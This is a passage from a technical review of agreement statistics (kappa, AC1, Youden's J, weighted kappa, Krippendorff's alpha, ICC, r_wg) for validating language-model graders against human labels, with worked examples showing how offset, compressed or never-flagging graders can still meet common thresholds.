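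Hertzberg and colleagues defend the increase, arguing that raters with different habits are less likely to agree by chance, so an index should rise with the mismatch when observed agreement stays the same. They criticise Scott's pi because it depends on how many disagreements there are but not on how they divide between the raters. AC1 has the same property. Their argument makes sense for someone asking whether two raters recognise the same condition, but it makes less sense for a developer who will publish the grader's violation rate, since the mismatch is then an error in the published result.

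McNemar's test checks whether two raters' disagreements are equally frequent in each direction. Hertzberg and colleagues apply it to two pathologists who each sorted 118 cases into a lower and a higher range of categories for carcinoma. The pathologists' kappa was 0.66, but in 16 of their 19 disagreements the same pathologist chose the higher range, a split that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003).

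### Rare violations

Feinstein and Cicchetti's first paradox is that kappa can be low despite high agreement if both raters use one label most of the time. For example, a grader that makes five misses and five false alarms on 100 transcripts has a kappa of 0.80 if half the transcripts are unsafe, but only 0.44 if 10 are.

Norman and colleagues describe an extreme case. The standard loading script for RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, always puts the better answer first. The correct label is therefore always "first", so chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is zero for every grader, however accurate. When the order was randomised, the study's 21 graders had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

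AC1 avoids this collapse but has a drawback. The table compares three graders on 100 transcripts, 10 of which are unsafe. Each grader agrees with the humans on 90 transcripts.

| | Kappa | Pi | Phi | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0.00 | −0.05 | undefined | 0.89 |
| Catches 5 violations, 5 false alarms | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Catches all 10 violations, 10 false alarms | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

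AC1 is highest for the grader that never flags anything. AC1 is reasonable for two careful raters who both find that nearly everything is fine, since a low kappa would understate how often they agree. But it provides almost no evidence that a grader can find rare violations. Kappa does expose the grader that never flags anything.

### Youden's J

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should choose graders by Youden's J instead of kappa, because kappa changes with the share of violations in the sample. J is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of violations that the grader flags, minus the false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe transcripts that it flags. Neither rate depends on the share of violations in the sample, as long as the grader's behavior on each kind of transcript stays the same. Balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2, ranks graders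 identically.

The case for J rests on the same kind of straight line as Thakur and colleagues' model of leniency. If a system's true violation rate is x, the grader reports

y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x) = FPR + J·x.

A true difference between two systems therefore shrinks by the factor J. The strict and lenient graders from the balanced sample both have a J of 0.60, so each turns a true gap of 10 points into 6. But for a system with a true violation rate of 5%, the strict grader reports 43% and the lenient one 3%. J is the slope of the line, and the level depends on FPR, which J alone does not reveal. (Anyone who knows both rates can solve the equation for x.)

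Collot and colleagues give an example from safety testing at Meta, with 1,000 labelled responses and a violation rate of 8.3%. The kappas and reported rates below follow from their published counts.

| | More sensitive grader | More cautious grader |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 24% | 43% |
| Safe responses flagged | 15% | 8% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Phi | 0.43 | 0.42 |
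| Reported violation rate | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Kappa is higher for the cautious grader, which misses 43% of violations, while J is higher for the sensitive grader, which reports more than twice the true violation rate. The sensitive grader is the better choice for a team that wants to catch violations, and the cautious one is better for a team that will publish the raw rate.

The two graders are closer in their ability to tell two systems apart, the task Collot and colleagues have in mind, than their J values would indicate. The sensitive grader preserves more of the true difference, but its reported rates also vary more from sample to sample because they are nearer to 50%. At this violation rate, the two effects almost cancel. Dividing J by the standard deviation of the grader's labels gives 1.55 for the sensitive grader and 1.53 for the cautious one. Phi is this ratio multiplied by the standard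 deviation of the human labels, which is the same for both graders, so their phis are nearly equal.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. In 75% of them, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the grader that best ranked five systems, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. They did not include kappa or phi in the simulation.

### How much of a low kappa is due to chance?

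The largest study of chance correction in graders is by Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people compare two chatbot answers and may call a tie, the graders agreed with humans 79% to 85% of the time, but the graders' kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap, which averages 38.6 percentage points, "kappa deflation". They attribute it to chance agreement of about one third, the rate expected with three equally common labels.

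The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e).

With 85% agreement and chance agreement (p_e) of one third, kappa is 0.775, or 7.5 points below raw agreement. At the same raw agreement, a kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 0.71, far too high for three balanced labels.

Most of the discrepancy probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues state that their agreement figure excludes ties, but they do not say the same of kappa, and they describe the MT-Bench labels as having three values. Kappa therefore appears to cover all the items, including the hard ones that the agreement figure leaves out.

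Figures from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, fit this reading closely. On answers to the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of 859 votes without ties, and on 66% of 1,343 votes with ties included. They therefore agreed on only about a third of the votes in which either side had a tie. With chance agreement of one half without ties and one third with them, the kappas are 0.70 and 0.49.

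| | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 66% |
| Kappa (approximate) | 0.70 | 0.49 |

Norman and colleagues in effect compare the top left figure with the bottom right one, a gap of 36 points. Ties account for 19 to 21 of those points, slightly more than half, and the correction for chance accounts for the other 15 to 17. The exact split depends on which step one takes first.

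The gap between agreement and kappa is much smaller in a study that counts ties in both figures. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested ways of reducing grader bias on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The best result, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, a gap of 16 points. Norman and colleagues report a gap of 39 points for the same model with a different prompt.

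Graders may do badly on ties because they rarely declare them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, so it disagreed with humans on nearly every query they had called a tie. Declaring too few ties is a systematic bias, and leaving ties out of the agreement figure hides it.

The trend across benchmarks also contradicts the explanation based on chance. The average gap falls from 38.6 points on MT-Bench to 24.0 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and to 10.4 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues say that Cohen's correction predicts this decline as labels go from three balanced values to two unbalanced ones, but for a given percent agreement, the correction is larger with two labels than with three, and larger still if the two are unbalanced. The gap on RewardBench is small because average agreement there is 91%,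 and at that level the formula for two balanced labels predicts a gap of 9 points.

The uncorrected 85% still isn't a good summary, but a kappa near 0.49 on MT-Bench isn't evidence of a poor grader. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports agreement of 0.478 between the benchmark's human raters, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected index.

How a paper handles ties and refusals can thus matter as much as which index it chooses. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on graders and found that authors almost never explained their handling of ties and refusals. In their invented set of 100 judgments, some of them "cannot assess", leaving those out gives 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42, while treating them as a third label gives 60% and 0.37. The mistake they discuss at most length is reporting Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients on yes/no labels as if they were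 separate pieces of evidence, but their audit lists no clear case of it.

### Chance correction and repeated runs

Chance correction also fails to expose a grader that repeats the same bias in every run. Norman and colleagues measured test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Qwen 3 8B, the grader with the strong position bias, still had an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs in MT-Bench and 37% in JudgeBench. The correction removes only the agreement expected from independent labelling. Two runs with the same position bias are not independent, so the correction does not remove the agreement that this bias produces.

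Kappa with the human labels doesn't reliably reveal position bias either. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, at 0.440 and 0.437, but swapping the order of the answers changed 7% of Claude's verdicts and 12% of Gemini's. Norman and colleagues' measure, how far the first position's share of wins deviates from an even split, does reveal it. But they report the deviation without its sign, so a reader also needs the share itself to know which position the grader favours.

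## What do weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and intraclass correlation detect?

Unweighted kappa treats scoring a 1 as a 5 as no worse than scoring a 4 as a 5. For ordered scores, researchers therefore use indices that account for the size of each disagreement, mainly quadratic weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. Unlike Pearson's r, most versions of these indices fall when a grader is too lenient or compresses its scores. But they fall slowly, and a grader that is wrong on every answer can still pass the usual thresholds.

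### Quadratic weighted kappa

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the quadratic version, a pair of scores i and j on a scale with q points gets the weight 1 − (i − j)²/(q − 1)², so identical scores earn full credit and scores at opposite ends of the scale earn none. The index then has the usual form (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), with weighted agreement in place of plain agreement. The factor (q − 1)² cancels, which leaves

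weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement) / (squared disagreement expected by chance).

The observed part is the mean squared error. For the chance part, pair each of the grader's scores with a human score drawn at random. The average squared difference is then var₁ + var₂ + D², where var₁ and var₂ are the variances of the grader's and the humans' scores, and D is the difference between their means. The MSE is the same sum minus twice the covariance, so

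**weighted kappa = 2·cov / (var₁ + var₂ + D²).**

Lawrence Lin proposed this expression in 1989 as the concordance correlation coefficient, for checking whether two instruments give the same readings. An offset raises D², and a mismatch in spread raises var₁ + var₂ relative to the covariance, so both lower the index. Weighted kappa is 2.5/3.5 = 0.71 for Grader A, who adds a point to every score, 1/1.5 = 0.67 for Grader B, who compresses the scores, and 1/2 = 0.50 for Grader C, who errs at random.

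Grader A does best even though it never gives the same score as the humans (its unweighted kappa is −0.23). A and C have the same MSE, but the disagreement expected by chance is 3.5 for A and only 2 for C. The offset adds to both the observed and the expected disagreement, because a grader that scores a point too high would also disagree more with randomly paired human scores. Weighted kappa divides observed by expected disagreement, so the larger denominator partly cancels the penalty for the offset.

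Lin's coefficient also equals Pearson's r multiplied by an accuracy factor, which is 1 when the means and standard deviations match and lower otherwise.

| | Pearson's r | Accuracy factor | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Grader B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Grader C | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

A reader can calculate the factor for any paper that reports both weighted kappa and r on the same scores by dividing the first by the second. A value well below 1 is a sign of offset or a mismatch in spread. It doesn't show which of the two, since A and B have nearly the same factor, or the direction. A grader that is a point too strict gets the same weighted kappa as A, and one that doubles every difference between answers gets the same value as one that halves it.

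### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, also divides observed by expected disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o/D_e.

In the interval version, which suits numerical scores, D_o is the average squared difference between scores given to the same item. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, regardless of item or rater. Alpha works with any number of raters and can handle missing scores.

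For A, D_o is 1. D_e, computed over all pairs of the 16 scores from A and the humans, is 3.2, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.2 = 0.69. For B, D_o is 0.5 and D_e is 1.6, which also gives 0.69. Someone who sees only the 0.69 can't tell whether to subtract a point from every score or to spread the scores further apart. For C, alpha is 0.53.

Alpha treats an offset more severely than weighted kappa does. Because it pools the two raters' scores, only half of D² enters the expected disagreement. In a large sample with two raters,

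alpha = (2·cov − D²/2) / (var₁ + var₂ + D²/2).

With no offset, this is the same as weighted kappa.

The value of alpha depends heavily on the version used. The nominal version, meant for unordered categories, counts every mismatch equally and gives A an alpha of −0.20 and B an alpha of 0.32. If a paper reports "Krippendorff's alpha" for a five-point scale without naming the version, the value for the same grader could be either −0.20 or 0.69.

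### Two forms of intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in scores into parts due to the items, the raters and everything else. It then reports the items' share of the total. The consistency form leaves differences between raters' average levels out of the total, and the absolute-agreement form includes them. For a grader and one set of human scores on n items, the usual formulas reduce to

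consistency ICC = 2·cov / (var₁ + var₂),

absolute-agreement ICC = 2·cov / (var₁ + var₂ + D² − V/n),

where V is the variance of the differences between grader and human, and all variances have n − 1 as the divisor. The term V/n removes the part of D² that chance alone would produce, and it is negligible in a large sample. The absolute-agreement ICC is then practically the same as weighted kappa, a correspondence that Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen described in 1973.

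| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Alpha (interval) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Like Pearson's r, the consistency ICC does not detect offset, but unlike r, it does detect compression. The version of B that gives decimals and exactly halves every difference between answers has an r of 1 but a consistency ICC of 0.80.

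Both forms also come in single-rater and average-rater versions. The average-rater version is higher because it estimates the reliability of the mean of all the raters' scores. For A and the humans, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.74 in the single-rater version and 0.85 in the average-rater version. The 0.85 describes the average of A's score and the human score, so a developer who will rely on the grader alone needs the single-rater version.

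*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation (ICC), because an ordinary correlation does not detect when one grader scores consistently higher than another. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the ICC was 0.957 among the students and 0.944 among the models, but 0.853 between the two groups' average scores, so each group was internally reliable but did not fully agree with the other.

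### How much bias passes a threshold

Suppose a grader is perfect except for an offset of d standard deviations of the human scores. Its variance and covariance both equal the human variance, so the formulas simplify to

weighted kappa = 1 / (1 + d²/2),

alpha = (4 − d²) / (4 + d²).

If a grader's average score is right but it shrinks every difference between scores to a fraction b of its true size, both indices equal 2b/(1 + b²) in a large sample.

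These formulas show how much bias a grader can have and still meet the common threshold for each statistic. Testing programmes commonly accept a weighted kappa of 0.70, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023). Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. One widely used guideline calls an ICC above 0.75 good and one above 0.90 excellent.

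| Threshold | Largest offset that passes, in standard deviations | Narrowest range that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa 0.70 | 0.93 | 41% of the human range |
| Alpha 0.667 | 0.89 | 38% |
| Alpha 0.80 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Absolute-agreement ICC 0.75 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Absolute-agreement ICC 0.90 | 0.47 | 63% |
| Consistency ICC, any value | no limit | as for absolute agreement |

On a five-point scale, human scores often have a standard deviation of about one point. A grader can therefore score nearly a full point too high throughout and still reach a weighted kappa of 0.70. Grader A, with an offset of 0.89 standard deviations, passes both the 0.70 threshold for weighted kappa and the 0.667 threshold for alpha. The halving grader scores even higher, at 0.80. If the average human score is 3, this grader turns every 1 into a 2 and every 5 into a 4, so it never uses either end of the scale.

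Real graders also make random errors, which leave less room for bias. With equal spreads, weighted kappa is r/(1 + d²/2), where r is the correlation and d is the offset in standard deviations. A grader that ranks the answers better can therefore be more biased and still reach the threshold of 0.70. The offset can be up to 0.76 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.90, and up to 0.53 with a correlation of 0.80.

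Small offsets barely change these statistics, because the formulas contain the square of the offset, d. An offset of 0.15 standard deviations lowers weighted kappa by about 1%, far less than the sampling error in a typical validation. Raising the agreement threshold therefore isn't a practical way to exclude a small bias.

### The same offset in a more varied sample

The statistic d is the offset divided by the standard deviation of the human scores, so the same offset gives a smaller d when the human scores vary more. The table shows an otherwise perfect grader that scores every answer 10 points too high on a 100-point scale.

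| Standard deviation of human scores | Weighted kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 20 points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 30 points | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The signed error is +10 in every row, yet the grader fails the 0.70 threshold in the first sample and looks excellent in the last. Adding some very good and very bad answers to the validation set, so that it covers the whole scale, will raise all of these indices without making the grader more accurate.

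Two results in the study by Li and colleagues probably reflect this. On STS-B, where raters judge how similar two sentences are, the models' average scores differed from the humans' by 10.2% of the scale on average, and the ICC was 0.905. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, the average difference was 10.0%, but the ICC was 0.582. The average error was about half a point on the scale from 0 to 5 on both benchmarks, yet the ICC was "excellent" on one and mediocre on the other. Less variation among the summaries would explain much of this, but not all of it, because Li and colleagues report that the correlation on SummEval was relatively high while the ICC was much lower. The accuracy factor measures that gap, so the models' scores must also have differed from the humans' in level or spread.

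Pooling the benchmarks has the same effect as adding extreme answers. The pooled ICC between humans and models was 0.853, but the ICC on three of the six individual benchmarks was between 0.51 and 0.59. Li and colleagues call a similar pattern within the panel of models a "reliability illusion" and recommend reporting each benchmark separately.

Changing the score of one item that both raters score identically can change weighted kappa. In an example from Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena's *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, one rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 2, 1 and 3, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.50. If both raters had given the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, weighted kappa would be just under 0.79, although they would disagree on the same two essays by the same amount.

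Doewes and colleagues also trained essay-scoring programs on real student essays with two human scores each. They combined the two scores by averaging them, adding them, or taking the higher one. For one essay question, adding instead of averaging raised weighted kappa from 0.675 to 0.702, which moved the program past the 0.70 threshold. For another, it raised weighted kappa from 0.71 to 0.78 but lowered unweighted kappa from 0.53 to 0.35. Doubling every score can't change weighted kappa, since the factor cancels, so the likely cause is rounding. Rounding an average to a whole number removes half-point differences that a sum preserves. The sum's finer scale also makes exact matches rarer.

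### Why educational testing has a separate rule for the mean

Testing companies met this problem long before language models became graders, because they used software to score essays. Three researchers at the testing company ETS published an influential set of guidelines in 2012. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, addressed software that complements human scorers on high-stakes tests. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, summarise the numerical limits:

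- Weighted kappa between software and humans should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between software and humans should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans, in either weighted kappa or correlation.
- The standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the average software score and the average human score divided by their pooled standard deviation, should be no more than 0.15.

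The last rule detects offsets that the other two miss. Suppose two humans have a weighted kappa of 0.80 with each other, and the software correlates with the humans at 0.80 but scores half a standard deviation too high. The software's weighted kappa with the humans is then 0.80/1.125 = 0.71. It passes the first two rules because 0.71 is above 0.70 and 0.09 below the humans' agreement with each other. It fails the last rule because its standardized mean difference is more than three times the limit. Grader A's standardized mean difference is 0.89, almost six times the limit.

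The mean-difference rule does not detect compression. The halving grader has a mean difference of zero and a weighted kappa of 0.80, so it passes both the mean-difference rule and the kappa rule. Detecting the compression requires comparing the two standard deviations.

An average over all students can also hide offsets that cancel. If software scores one group 0.3 points too high and an equally large group 0.3 points too low, the mean difference across both groups is zero. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) report notable differences between e-rater's and humans' average scores for certain demographic groups on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

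The Texas Education Agency still uses this approach. Its *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) evaluates the software that scored written answers in the state's reading and language arts tests. The report gives exact agreement, weighted kappa and the standardized mean difference for each question, overall and by student group. About 72% of the 9.7 million answers received only the software's score, so even a small offset would have affected about seven million answers. The agency checked the software on a random sample that people also scored, and all 24 questions met its criteria.

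Other writers cite the kappa threshold but omit the mean rule. For example, Doewes and colleagues state only the 0.70 threshold when they describe what Williamson and colleagues consider acceptable.

ETS researchers have also proposed an index that penalises offset much more heavily. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) compares the software's scores with the "true" human score, meaning the average that many human raters would give the response:

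PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against the true score) / (variance of the true scores).

The denominator of PRMSE contains only the variation among the responses, so a larger offset can't inflate it. If we treat the human scores in the running example as true scores, PRMSE is 0.20 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.20 for C. Grader A, which ranks first on weighted kappa, ties with C for last on PRMSE.

Casabianca and colleagues show that PRMSE, like any index based on total squared error, favours compressed scores. For a given correlation, weighted kappa is highest when the human and machine scores have the same mean and standard deviation, so a developer who maximises it has no incentive to compress. PRMSE also requires several human scores for at least some responses, and it has no accepted threshold.

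Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question with a PRMSE of only 0.25 but a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01. If PRMSE and kappa were computed from the same scores on the same responses, a kappa of 0.86 with such a small mean difference would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.43. The figures therefore probably come from different samples or from scores rounded in different ways.

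### Weighted kappa next to the signed error

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports enough to separate these faults. Five open-weight language models scored essays from three collections, and the paper gives weighted kappa, signed error and both standard deviations. It does not give the correlation, but the formula for weighted kappa gives an approximate value. The value is approximate because the published figures average over two sets of essays in each collection. The table covers the best grader in the study, Llama 3.1 70B.

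| What the grader scored | Weighted kappa | Signed error | SD of human scores | SD of grader's scores | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DREsS, language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| DREsS, content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| ASAP 2.0, overall, short prompt | 0.53 | −0.39 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
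| ASAP 2.0, overall, full rubric | 0.60 | −0.05 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English, scored from 1 to 5. On ELLIPSE, weighted kappa is nearly three times as high for cohesion as for grammar, mostly because the grader's grammar scores are offset from the human scores by about one point. Without that offset, weighted kappa for grammar would be about 0.49. The implied correlations for cohesion and grammar are much closer, so the low kappa doesn't mean that the grader can hardly judge grammar. Weighted kappa reacts strongly here because the offset is about one and a half times the standard deviation of the human scores.

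The DREsS results show why the reaction isn't enough. Weighted kappa is higher for language than for content, yet the grader is half a point too strict on language and only slightly too lenient on content. Someone choosing which score to publish unadjusted might therefore prefer the content score, despite its lower kappa. Kucia and colleagues attribute the weak result on content to inconsistent scoring, and the low implied correlation for content supports that explanation. The grader's content scores also vary less than the humans', with a standard deviation of 0.70 against 0.99, and its spread is narrower in every row of the table.

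ASAP 2.0 consists of essays by American school students, scored from 1 to 6. When Kucia and colleagues replaced a short prompt with the full rubric, weighted kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.60. The implied correlation stayed the same, so the rubric did not seem to help the grader tell good essays from bad ones. It raised kappa by nearly removing the offset and widening the range of scores, which a simple adjustment to the scores could also have done.

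### Alpha or AC2 on skewed scores

Alpha, weighted kappa and the ICC can all be low when nearly every answer gets the same score, even if the raters rarely disagree. This is the ordered-score version of Feinstein and Cicchetti's first paradox. Some researchers therefore prefer AC2, which extends Gwet's AC1 to ordered scores. It uses the same weights as weighted kappa but a different chance term:

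p_e = T / (q(q − 1)) × Σ π_k(1 − π_k),

where q is the number of points on the scale, T is the sum of the weights over all q² combinations of scores, and π_k is the average share of the two raters' scores that fall on point k. When one score dominates, p_e approaches zero and AC2 stays close to the weighted agreement.

Quarfoot and Levine (2016) argue for AC2 with an invented example in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* Three teams of three raters estimate the experience of seven pilots. One team gives 20 scores of 1 and a single 2, so its raters disagree on only one pilot, yet its alpha is exactly zero. Another team's raters disagree on all seven pilots, but their scores are more spread out, and their team has the highest alpha of the three.

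Quarfoot and Levine found the same pattern in real data from eight experts, who rated 12 geometry problems for 14 qualities on a nine-point scale. For one quality, how likely a problem is to give students a positive view of mathematics, alpha and two forms of kappa were between 0.17 and 0.20. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which assumes that chance scores are spread evenly over the scale, was 0.61, and AC2 was 0.71. With so few problems and raters, the standard errors were often about 0.2. They also ran simulations and concluded that Brennan–Prediger and AC2 are more robust to skewed scores.

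In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with human raters at Bloomberg on a four-point scale for legal search results. They concluded that alpha can mislead when scores are skewed, and that AC2 and rank correlations are better for choosing a grader.

| | Percent agreement | Alpha | AC2 (quadratic) | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
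| Mistral | 42% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 30% | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

These results give little support to the conclusion. AC2 is higher than alpha for every grader, but that doesn't make it a better index. GPT-4o ranks first, Mistral second and the smaller Prometheus last on both indices, and the only change among the other three is that Llama moves up by a small margin. More interestingly, Llama has the second-highest rank correlation but the lowest percent agreement. Pradhan and colleagues take this as a strength in ranking, but a grader with a large offset or a compressed scale typically shows the same pattern. They don't report signed errors, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

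AC2's stability on skewed scores is a drawback when checking for bias. In the next table, humans give 90 of 100 answers a 5 and the other 10 a 3, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Grader | Signed error | Weighted kappa | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer a 5 | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Gives a 3 to five of the ten weak answers and to five good ones | 0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
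| Scores every answer one point too low | −1.00 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

AC2 can't distinguish a grader that misses every weak answer from one that finds half of them. It also gives 0.86 to a grader that is wrong about every answer, while alpha falls to 0.18. In the running example, AC2 is 0.77 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.80 for C, so it rates B, the compressing grader, highest.

Alpha's zero for the first team of pilot raters has some justification. The raters nearly always gave the same score, but their scores provide no evidence that they could recognise an experienced pilot. Like AC1, AC2 is a poor choice for validating a grader that has to find rare bad answers. It is also a poor choice when a developer will publish the grader's average score. A low alpha on a skewed sample doesn't prove that the grader is bad, since the sample may contain too few weak answers to test it.

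## Why does r_wg report strong agreement among graders who share a bias?

Alpha and the intraclass correlation compare the disagreement between raters with the variation among items, so they need many items. Sometimes there is only one, as when ten managers rate a colleague or five graders score a single report. In such cases, organizational psychologists use r_wg ("wg" stands for "within-group"), which compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that random answering would produce. Only differences between the raters enter the calculation, so an error they all make has no effect on it.

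### One item, several raters

R. H. Finn proposed the index in 1970. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, developed it in a research report, and the journal version of 1984 became the standard reference. For one item,

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ²_E,

where s² is the variance of the raters' scores, with the number of raters minus one as the divisor, and σ²_E is the variance expected from random answering. Finn assumed that random raters would choose every option equally often. On a scale from 1 to A, the average score would then be (A + 1)/2 and the average squared score (A + 1)(2A + 1)/6. Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives

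σ²_E = (A² − 1) / 12,

which is 2 on a five-point scale. If all raters give the same score, r_wg is 1, and if their scores vary as much as random answers, it is 0. Raters who disagree even more produce a negative value, which researchers usually replace with zero. Simulations in *Statistical properties of the rWG(J) index of agreement* (2001) show that this replacement biases the multi-item form of the index upward, but only negligibly when agreement is high.

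Grader A adds a point to every score, so it always differs from the human by one point. The variance of two scores one point apart is 0.5, so r_wg is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 on every answer. The table gives the average r_wg over the eight answers for this and other combinations of raters.

| Raters | Average r_wg |
|---|---|
| Grader A and one human | 0.75 |
| Grader B (compresses) and one human | 0.88 |
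| Grader C (errs at random) and one human | 0.75 |
| Grader A and four humans who agree | 0.90 |
| Four identical runs of Grader A and one human | 0.90 |
| Five identical runs of Grader A | 1.00 |

With two raters, s² is half the squared difference between their scores, so the average r_wg equals 1 − MSE/(2σ²_E). Ranking graders by average r_wg is therefore the same as ranking them by mean squared error, so A and C tie, and B, the compressing grader, does best. In one respect r_wg is better than weighted kappa, because its denominator is fixed and a developer can't raise it by adding very good and very bad answers to the sample.

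The last three rows cover larger groups. One biased grader among four humans gives the same r_wg, 0.90, as one human among four biased graders, because the formula does not depend on which raters are right. Removing the human from the second group makes agreement perfect, although every score is still a point too high.

### Longer scales and longer rubrics

The same offset lowers r_wg less on a longer scale, because random answers would be further apart. The next table is for two raters who differ by a constant amount, and it uses the traditional threshold of 0.70 for acceptable agreement.

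| Scale | Variance from random answering | r_wg for a one-point offset | Largest offset that reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.1 points |
| 1 to 7 | 4 | 0.88 | 1.5 points |
| 1 to 10 | 8.25 | 0.94 | 2.2 points |
| 0 to 100 | 850 | above 0.99 | 22.6 points |

On all four scales, an offset of about a quarter of the range meets this standard. On the 100-point scale, the limit is almost as large as the 23-point leniency Tiwari found in LLaMA-3-8B. James and colleagues warn that adding needless points to a scale inflates the index, and they call it poor research practice to do so on purpose.

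Many rubrics have several items, and r_wg(J) is the version for the average of J items:

r_wg(J) = J·r / (J·r + 1 − r),

where r is 1 minus the items' average variance divided by σ²_E. Ten rubric items that each have an r_wg of 0.75 give 7.5/7.75 = 0.97. Two raters could even differ by two points on seven of the ten items and by one point on the other three, all on a five-point scale, and still have an r_wg(J) of 0.74.

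This increase comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result on the reliability of averages. The formula assumes that errors on different items are independent, so that they partly cancel when averaged. That is reasonable for lapses of attention, but a grader that is a point too lenient on every item is also a point too lenient on average. A longer rubric therefore raises the index without making the grader more accurate.

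### Correcting for a shared bias

James and colleagues recognised that if a group of raters tends to choose flattering or socially desirable answers, the clustering of their scores looks like true agreement and makes the index too high. They proposed replacing the uniform distribution with a "null distribution", the scores that raters with the suspected bias would give if they had no real information about the item. For leniency, this distribution is skewed toward the top of the scale, and for a pull toward the middle, it is a triangle that peaks at the midpoint.

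In the paper's main example, ten judges rate one person on a five-point scale. On the first item, five judges give a 4 and five give a 5, so the variance is 0.28. The judges also rate five similar items in much the same way.

| Null distribution | Expected variance | r_wg for one item | r_wg(J) for six items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Small skew | 1.34 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Moderate skew | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
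| Large skew | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.78 |

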